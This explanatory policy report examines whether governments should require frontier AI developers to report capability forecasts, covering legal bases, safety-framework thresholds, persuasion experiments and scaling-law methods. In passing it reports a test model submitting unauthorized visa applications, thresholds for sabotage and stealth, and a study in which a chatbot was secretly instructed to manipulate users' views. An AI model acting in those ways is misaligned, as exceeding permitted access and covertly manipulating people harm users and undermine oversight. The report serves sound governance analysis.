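# Requiring frontier AI developers to report capability forecasts to government, and the legal basis for it

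## What a capability forecast is and why a government would demand one

A capability forecast is an AI developer's estimate of when its models will reach a stated ability, including how uncertain the developer is about the date. Governments care mostly about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, either through human misuse or through the model's own actions. Examples include helping someone make a biological weapon and carrying out a cyberattack without human direction. The companies in a position to make these forecasts are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

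Since 2023, governments have tried several ways of learning what frontier AI developers are building. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits companies that sign it to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. The United States has no equivalent, and whether any existing American statute could support one is disputed.

Suppose that in January a developer is preparing a large training run for a model it expects to finish in August and start selling in November. Its staff estimate a 50% chance that this model will give someone with no laboratory training real help in producing a dangerous pathogen, and an 80% chance that at least one of the company's models will do so by the end of the following year. Those two estimates, with the reasoning behind them, are a capability forecast.

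The fullest forecast is a curve that gives, for each date t, the probability that one of the developer's models will have given that help by then. It is written F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the date a model first does so. The developer in the example has stated two points on the curve. A range of dates is less informative but serves the same purpose. Both versions need a definition of "real help" precise enough for people to agree later whether a model gives it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the forecast was right.

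### Four documents that are not forecasts

Over two years the same company might write five documents about this one ability, and only one of them is a forecast:

| Document | Date | Content in the pathogen example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The previous year | If a model gives novices real help with a pathogen, the company will add certain safeguards before release |
| Capability forecast | January | 50% chance that the August model gives such help; 80% chance that some model does by the end of next year |
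| Notice of planned training | February | A training run of a given size will start in March at a named data center |
| Evaluation result | September | Novices with access to the finished model planned the work better than novices with only a search engine |
| Incident report | December | A customer got around the safeguards and obtained part of a laboratory protocol |

An evaluation is a test of what an existing model can do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer could report from biological testing, including the methods, the size and skills of the testing team, and evidence that the model improves on what people can already do without AI. Another laboratory could in principle repeat such a test, but the only way to check a forecast is to wait and compare it with what happens. The paper also lists upcoming training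 runs and anticipated uses of a model, but not the date at which a developer expects a capability to arrive. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes an early warning system, but its warnings begin only when someone finds the capability in a model, which in the example happens in September, eight months after the forecast.

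Incident reports come even later. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), this was prompted by Anthropic's disclosure that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials heard about it in October. A stricter deadline would have shortened the delay, but an incident can only be reported after it happens.

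The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body to which the largest developers belong. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes incident reporting, in which a company reports to an authority after a defined event, from information sharing, which is proactive and continuous, runs in several directions, and depends on trust. A compulsory forecast would mix the two awkwardly, since it looks ahead as information sharing does but travels one way under legal compulsion. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme exposes them to reporting duties. This warning deserves some skepticism because the Forum speaks for the firms that such duties would bind, but the incentive is plausible. A company that writes down a 50% chance of helping a novice toward a weapon has also written down that it foresaw the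 harm. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

A notice of planned training is the closest thing to a capability forecast, because it also concerns a model that does not exist yet. Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a voluntary version in 2023 in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Developers would send the British government a "training run report", ideally at least a month before training and again a month before deployment, covering the computing power used, the chips and their location, and any test results. These are all facts or plans within the company's control, unlike what the model will be able to do. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the computing figures partly so that officials could forecast capabilities themselves, which is the main alternative to requiring forecasts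 from developers. But officials would lack much of what the developer knows, such as how smaller trial versions of the model scored or what is new in its training data.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy for dangerous capabilities. Under it, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, extra safeguards become necessary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. This threshold is close to the pathogen example but has no date, so a company can have a careful framework without any view on whether the threshold is six months or six years away. A framework can also include a forecast. METR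 (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework, based largely on the European code, with a separate heading for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

### The information gap

The main argument for demanding forecasts is that developers learn about new capabilities much earlier than the government does. Mulani and Whittlestone describe a "foresight gap" in which the government cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming and so reacts to product launches, as governments did after ChatGPT. Developers watch results during training, and they often use the finished model inside the company for a while before anyone else can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI apparently worked with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 before the public could. *Internal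 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use generates none of the information that users, outside researchers, journalists and competitors produce once a model is on the market.

The delay may grow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and only 20% expected public release. These are opinions from a small group about one kind of model, but the reasons they gave are commercial and would apply more widely: a private model speeds up its owner's research, and competitors cannot train cheaper copies on its answers.

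Counting should also start before release. In the pathogen example, the danger begins in August, because a thief could take the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as soon as they exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders may find it especially difficult to judge what the most advanced unreleased models can do, and therefore how bad a theft would be. According to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized processors, but running it takes only a few, and the weights of the best openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023 and that users had posted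 the weights on public websites within a week.

Governments are slow, often for good reasons. Preparing for a model that helps novices with pathogens might mean getting DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders for dangerous sequences, a measure Anderljung and colleagues recommend, or hiring biologists who can read the developer's test results, or changing the law. A government could do little of this between a September evaluation and a November launch. Starting in January would give it time for some of it, but not all. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cautions, however, that early warning "helps little if there can be no response to it". Its example of a response is a requirement that a model with sophisticated hacking abilities go first to the people who defend critical infrastructure.

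Part of the gap is on the government's side. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the *Code of Practice*'s safety chapter complained that at the European AI Office, which oversees the code, it is "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it means for the office's work. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit. Such a unit could use forecasts from companies, but an office without one would get little use from them.

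A more basic doubt is whether developers themselves can predict capabilities far enough ahead. Anderljung and colleagues based their case for regulation on the claim that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and that nobody can reliably predict which models will have them. They concluded that rules should cover models that *could* have such capabilities, before anyone knows whether they do. If they are right, requiring forecasts would inform government less than it appears to, because developers will sometimes be as surprised as regulators. The forecasts could still be useful, since even a developer's poor estimate can be better than one an official would make with less data, though how much better is an empirical question.

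### Technical and legal terms

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like this measure because a company has to budget for compute and knows the figure roughly in advance. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The American reporting order of 2023 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

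Compute works as a first filter, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would then take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest, so a model that helps novices with pathogens could fall below a threshold that once covered it. The threshold also covers many models that are far from the frontier. The European code was drafted on the assumption that 5 to 15 companies would face its systemic-risk duties, but its drafters warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years.

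The legal instruments differ in who makes them and how easily they can be undone. A statute passed by a legislature stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it. It can impose duties on private companies only by drawing on a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. The 2023 order drew on the Defense Production Act of 1950. An agency rule falls between a statute and an executive order. An agency writes it under the authority of a statute, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published a draft rule that would have required developers to report their development activities, their cybersecurity measures and the results of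 red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model.

The European code binds only those who sign it, but it is tied to a statute. Article 55(1) of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Signing the code is one way to show compliance, and CSET notes that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. None of the four obligations mentions forecasting by name, and the request for dates appears only in the code.

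### From 2023 to December 2026

In July 2023, several leading developers voluntarily promised the White House to report what their systems could and could not do. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made part of this reporting mandatory for models above the compute threshold. Companies had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model weights, and what red-teaming had found. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Bureau of Industry and Security had finished its reporting rule.

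Europe moved the other way and published the final version of its code, including the provision on estimated timelines, on July 10, 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The US government returned to voluntary commitments in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation built on independent audits and internal controls. The task force called the October demand for incident reports a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but Aydogan found no penalties or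 means of enforcement in its statement.

According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies agreed in early December that each would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place and aims to hold a board-level compliance review. The roadmap includes a timeline for the controls, but none of the commitments concerns when the models will become able to do what the controls are meant to stop. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills before Congress, which has passed none of them.

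Most duties in force require developers to report facts or plans, and few require predictions. In most places, a developer that held the January forecast from the pathogen example could therefore keep it private, even where it had to hand over its safety framework, test results or incident reports.

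## What developers would have to forecast, and which developers

A forecasting duty has to name the abilities it covers. Developers already list abilities in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks. Eleven include chemical or biological weapons, and nearly all include cyberattacks. Only six include AI models that do AI research, and two, Google DeepMind's and the chipmaker Nvidia's, include persuasion.

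The three best-known developers have revised their documents since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, in addition to its older *Preparedness Framework*.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
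|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons | Three tiers | Has a defined level |
| Cyber operations | No threshold | Three tiers | Has a defined level |
| Persuasion | No threshold | Named as a risk, but without tiers | Has a defined level, for "harmful manipulation" |
| Autonomy and AI research | Thresholds for automated research and for models in a position to commit sabotage | Three tiers for loss of control | Levels for machine learning research and for stealth |

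The gaps in Anthropic's column need careful interpretation. An earlier version of its policy covered cyber operations, and the company uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Here, developers would have to forecast the arrival of the first model that lets people without specialist training make a known weapon. OpenAI places this at its second tier. A model reaches that tier when it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's lower threshold is nearly the same, and its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

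Developers cannot safely let this event happen, so they measure a proxy for it. In an uplift trial, novices attempt a planning or laboratory task, some with the model and some with ordinary search tools. According to METR, Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers could forecast the ratio of the two groups' success rates, and a government could set a threshold for that ratio. For example, a threshold of 2 would be met if 30% of the people with the model finished a harmless version of the task and 15% of the others did.

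If the second group could use last year's AI model, each new model might look only slightly better than the one before, and none would cross the threshold even as the total help grew. Fixing the baseline at 2021 avoids this, though the trial gets harder to run as AI answers appear in ordinary search engines. Anthropic uses a different baseline for its higher threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. To compare companies' forecasts, a government would have to pick one baseline for everyone.

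Leading developers have little left to forecast about the novice threshold, and Anthropic already applies the safeguards that go with it. Anthropic would still have to forecast when a model will cross its higher threshold, which concerns weapons that do not exist yet and could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that now limits such work, so that a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

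An uplift trial is little use for that, because there are too few such specialists to recruit for a comparison and the work is too dangerous to attempt. Anthropic (2026) also revised the wording of this threshold in May to match the danger it had in mind more closely, so a forecast made in April would have concerned a slightly different event. Each forecast needs its own definition of the event, which stays fixed even if the company's framework later changes.

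OpenAI points out that much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear and radiological weapons is secret, and that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting. A developer asked to predict when a model would reach a dangerous capability in this area would lack information that the government holds. Unless officials helped, a company's CBRN forecast would in practice cover only chemical and biological weapons.

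### Cyber operations

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about. A model reaches OpenAI's third tier when it can build such exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or when it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a goal.

This is probably the easiest of the four areas to measure. Testers can run real software on an isolated network, set the model to work on it and count the exploits that succeed. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. A forecast would need a list of named programs, a time limit and a budget. It would also need to specify the version of each program, because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws, and a program may become much harder to attack within months.

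OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows how suddenly a company can learn that a model may have reached a capability threshold. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after expert advice and a few days of test results. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. The company then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

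OpenAI concluded only that it could no longer rule out that Astra had the capability. A forecast of "critical cyber capability by August" would therefore be right if it meant the date when OpenAI could no longer rule the capability out, but unproven if it meant the date when the model had it. The first date is useful because it comes earlier and is when the extra safeguards start. But it depends on the tests as well as the model, so a company with weak tests could reach it sooner than a company with good tests and an equally capable model. The safest approach is to ask for both dates.

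### Autonomy and automated AI research

Governments worry about models that can do AI research because such models could make all the other forecast capabilities arrive sooner. Anthropic gives the most detailed threshold. It is crossed if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

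In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and better algorithms make that power three times as effective, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold effective scale-up (9 × 9).

This test is more demanding than it sounds, because a company could double the pace of its algorithmic progress and still fall well short of the threshold. If automation doubled that pace and the supply of chips grew as before, the scale-up would be 3 × 3<sup>2</sup> = 27, which is only one and a half times the normal rate. To reach 81 through algorithms alone, algorithmic progress would have to triple its pace, since 3 × 3<sup>3</sup> = 81. Anthropic warns against confusing the doubling that the threshold requires with a doubling of researchers' productivity.

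The doubling is also hard to date. The company has to compare current progress with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, over at least three generations of models. It must also judge how much of the change comes from automation and how much from extra staff or chips. Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

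OpenAI's equivalent is a superhuman research agent, or a "generational" improvement in models at about five times the usual speed. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody has defined a generational improvement or a way to compare one release with another. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked area in the GPT-5.5 safety documentation with no outside evaluators. It proposes using METR's time horizon instead, which measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time, and halting development when that reaches two months.

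A time horizon suits a forecast well, even for people who oppose halting there. It is a single number, an independent body can measure it, and past models provide a trend. But it measures tasks rather than the pace of research, and a model might manage two-month tasks without doubling that pace, or the reverse. A government could ask developers to forecast when a model will reach each milestone.

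Anthropic's threshold for sabotage raises a different problem because it depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and deception. Anthropic decides how much access its own models get, so a forecast for this threshold would be partly a prediction about technology and partly a statement of the company's plans. A reporting form should have a separate section for each.

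### The dispute over persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped covering persuasion in its main safety framework. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead handle the risk through its rules on model behavior, its limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that this would include monitoring how people use the models after release.

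Persuasion fits badly partly because of how companies define serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A manipulated election might cause neither, yet a government could still consider it one of the worst possible outcomes.

By contrast, the EU's *Code of Practice* names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with CBRN, cyber offense and loss of control. It also calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of its compliance with the code, but it includes no tiers for harmful manipulation, only a statement that the company's approach "remains exploratory". The fuller document behind the summary may contain more, but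 a company that has not defined a tier cannot forecast when its model will reach it.

Two experiments from 2026 are relevant to this dispute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

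The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

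The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted most of the differences in persuasion between groups, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

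In the fourth study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI model raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on a new donation.

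Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a scenario closer to what a government might fear. They built a working chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

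The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, those effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the researchers could not distinguish the smaller one from zero. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and it never came up for 40% of the participants the chatbot was supposed to persuade. Even among those it reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

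The two results are compatible, because Velez and colleagues found a large effect from open persuasion in the same group of people. Current models are very persuasive in a long conversation about politics, but people rarely have one with a chatbot. The hidden effect could be larger than measured, because the instruction was deliberately restrained and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. However, paying people to use the chatbot and choosing a topic on which few had firm views probably increased the measured effect.

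A forecast about persuasion depends on how the threshold is defined. Models are already "more persuasive than expert humans in a text conversation", but they are not yet "able to shift public opinion secretly in ordinary use", at least at the level of exposure tested. When they cross that second threshold depends on how often people discuss politics with chatbots and how hard a company is willing to push, neither of which is a property of the model. It is also unclear what counts as manipulation, since someone who changes their mind after hearing accurate facts has arguably not been manipulated. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* notes conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to the individual helps, so it is unclear which ability a test should look for.

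This partly supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring how people use its models. But a company's monitoring doesn't protect users when the company itself gives the hidden instruction, as in the case Velez and colleagues studied. They recommend independent audits of chatbots' answers. The EU has good reason to keep manipulation on its list, but forecasts add less for manipulation than for the other three areas, and a government that starts with only some of the areas could add it last.

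### What existing proposals ask for

No proposal fully specifies what developers would have to forecast and which developers would have to do it. Kolt and colleagues divide what developers would report into development plans, risks and safeguards. The government would see all three, while other developers and independent experts would see only the risks and safeguards. A forecast doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. The probability that a model will help a novice make a pathogen is information about risk, but the evidence for it, such as the results of an unfinished training run, is what a company would want to hide from competitors. One solution would be to share the forecast dates with other developers and experts but give the evidence only to the government.

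*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the government do the forecasting, through a federal unit that predicts security-relevant capabilities and alerts national security advisers in an emergency. The unit could draw on regular government interviews with developers' employees and on auditors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. The paper also proposes response plans with "triggers" for action. Such triggers would make a forecast more useful, because officials would know what a 50% chance of a given capability obliges them to do.

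A single forecast date for each ability may not be enough. In one of their scenarios, one generation of AI models makes a company's research two to three times faster, and the next makes it about ten times faster. If the company had forecast only when its research would double in speed, that forecast would have given officials no warning of how soon the tenfold stage would follow. A form could therefore cover at least two levels of each ability.

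An October 2026 framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would describe current practice, but officials could use them to check forecasts. If a company predicted that automated research was years away while its models already ran most of its experiments, officials could ask it to explain the discrepancy.

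### A completed form

The developer in the pathogen example, whose models do not yet give novices real help, might send the government the following form in January. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Capability | A model gives people with no laboratory training real help in producing a dangerous pathogen |
| Threshold | In a trial with 100 novices, those with the model finish a harmless version of the work at least twice as often as those with only the search tools of 2021 |
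| Test conditions | Safeguards off, and the model has the best tools available |
| Probability that at least one of the company's models has crossed the threshold | 5% by June 30; 50% by August 31; 80% by December 31 of next year |
| Evidence | The current model scored a ratio of 1.3 in last year's trial. A small trial version of the new model answers 71% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, against 58% for the current model |
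| Assumptions | The training run starts in March with the planned computing power, and biology papers stay in the training data |
| What would change the estimate | If the half-trained model scores below 65% on the same questions in May, the August figure falls to 25%. If the company removes virology papers from the data, it falls to 15%. If a rival's similar model crosses the threshold first, it rises to 70% |

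Safeguards are off in the trial because someone who stole the model could remove them. The date is when a capable model exists, even if the trial that proves it ends a month later.

Officials can subtract each of the three probabilities from the next to estimate when the threshold will be crossed. This gives a 45% chance that it is crossed in July or August, when the new model is due, and a 30% chance that it is crossed in the sixteen months after that. If August passes without the capability, the chance of a crossing by the end of next year would be (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 60%, so officials would still have reason to prepare.

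The last two rows may be the most useful. Officials can learn from them what to ask about in May and how far the outcome depends on the company's own choices, such as whether to remove the virology papers. They also make it harder for the company to excuse a wrong forecast, because it has said in advance what would justify a revision.

Public predictions are usually much less detailed. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. This prediction included a date but no probability, threshold or list of what would change it, and "could enable" is open to many interpretations.

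Companies may not know enough to give precise forecasts. Anthropic's early policy called for tests with enough safety margin to give warning before a sixfold scale-up carried a model past a threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Given these limits, a form that allows wide ranges would be better than one that requires a single date.

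### Which developers a duty would cover

Training compute is the usual test. A standard estimate of the compute for a model's main training is six operations for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in the 2023 US executive order. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the run will exceed either threshold. The formula leaves out later training, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and that part is less predictable.

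The objection to a compute test is that compute is a weak indicator of danger. One reason is the progress in algorithms that Barnett describes. Another is that much of what a model can do comes from additions made after training, such as tools and scaffolding, the software that lets it work through long tasks. Because of these additions, OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model as a lower bound on its abilities. A developer could considerably improve an old model's hacking ability without a new training run, and a compute test would not detect the change.

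Compute thresholds are usually defended on the grounds that compute can be measured before training ends, while danger cannot. This defense is stronger for a forecasting duty than for most other rules. If a law banned every model above a threshold, a poor proxy for danger would do real damage because it would eliminate harmless models. Under a forecasting duty, the threshold only determines which developers must file a forecast, and the forecast itself covers danger. The developer of a harmless large model would just have some extra paperwork. Missing a dangerous small model is the more serious error, but lowering the threshold to catch it would bring in many more companies, and officials would have to read their forecasts.

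A law could instead use a test based on the company rather than the model, and cover any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and computing. Spending appears in company accounts, and it would not change each time engineers found a more efficient way to train. The test would also exempt small firms. But accounts are usually available only after the year has ended, and a large company may spend billions on products that have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. A small team that trains its model cheaply on a larger model's answers would not be covered.

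The most direct way to decide which developers must forecast is by the capabilities their models have demonstrated. A developer would owe forecasts once one of its models had come within a stated distance of a threshold, for instance a ratio of 1.3 in the pathogen trial. This works well for companies with a series of models, because the last one shows roughly where the next will start. It fails for a newcomer whose first serious model is already dangerous, because the duty would begin only after that model had crossed the threshold. It also gives companies a reason not to test their models, unless the government requires the tests or runs them.

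The tests can be combined, so that a developer would be covered if it planned a run above a compute threshold or had a model of any size with worrying results. It would then forecast for all its models, including those it keeps for its own use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) similarly argues for reviewing developers instead of individual models, because today's systems get their abilities from a combination of models, scaffolding and compute. Covering developers also suits the forecast, which is about when any of the company's models will cross a capability threshold. Anthropic would have third parties decide which developers must provide risk analyses, while trying to spare the smaller ones. That is more flexible than a statutory threshold, but a company could not be sure at the start of the year whether it had to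 submit a forecast.

Most companies that adapt someone else's openly available model would still not have to report. They do little training, spend little and may never test for dangerous abilities. Requiring a forecast from each of them would be impractical, so the original developer's forecast would have to include what others could plausibly do with the model after its release.

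## How developers make the forecasts

The January form in the pathogen example gives a 50% chance by the end of August, based on one trial result and two test scores. A company can turn scores into a date by extending a curve fitted to smaller models, extending a trend across past models, watching for warning signs, or asking people who know the field. A careful company would do all four and compare the answers.

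### Scaling laws

Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and their "loss" measures how badly they do it. Loss falls smoothly as training grows. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, where N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, because nobody can fully predict what comes next in a text. Developers estimate the other constants by fitting the curve to real training runs. If the developer balances N and D optimally, the formula reduces to one that depends only on compute, L(C) = aC<sup>b</sup> + c, where b is negative.

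To use the formula, a developer trains a series of small models, records the final loss of each, fits the constants, and enters the compute it plans to use for the big run. If b were −0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the removable part of the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how, shortly after the GPT-4 run started, the company accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

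The small models have to be very well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the scaling law to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million. They got an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but could see none when they tried only 4 or 16. They warn that even with 256, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

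Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a government could not use even a perfect loss forecast to predict when a model will help someone make a pathogen. If one token in 10,000 concerns laboratory work, a model could halve its loss on those tokens and lower its overall loss by only about 0.005%.

Long tasks make forecasting even harder. A model that gets each step of a 20-step protocol right 80% of the time will finish the whole protocol about 1% of the time (0.80<sup>20</sup>). At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, and at 97% it finishes 54% of the time. The model's success rate on each step improves gradually, but anyone who tests only the whole protocol sees the ability appear almost suddenly.

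Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this link from loss to ability holds by reexamining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped late, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. The same task could also show different patterns in different studies. One test of common sense followed a clear trend in one set of experiments but went up and down in another that used a different number of answer choices.

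Researchers at Apple are more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict test scores directly from compute:

−log Q = A / C<sup>α</sup>

Here Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses. The curve, fitted to smaller runs, predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute, with an average error of 2.0 percentage points across twelve standard tests. The largest error was 5.6 points, on grade-school math. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicted a model's final accuracy from early in its own training, extrapolating across about an 18-fold increase in compute, with a typical error of one or two points.

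These results are useful to a developer that wants to predict a model's score on an ordinary test seven months ahead, but less useful for a forecast of several years. If computing power triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, a 6.7-fold increase takes about 21 months. The fit also assumes the same kind of model trained on the same mix of data, and a company would probably change its methods in that time.

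The fits also work only if the small models can already do some of the task. Krajewski and colleagues dropped runs that scored less than five points above chance. When OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding scores, it left out the 15 hardest problems and used only those that every small model solved at least once in many attempts. But a government wants forecasts of abilities that current models lack, so the developer has to forecast performance on an easier substitute, such as the laboratory questions on the January form, and argue that the two are correlated.

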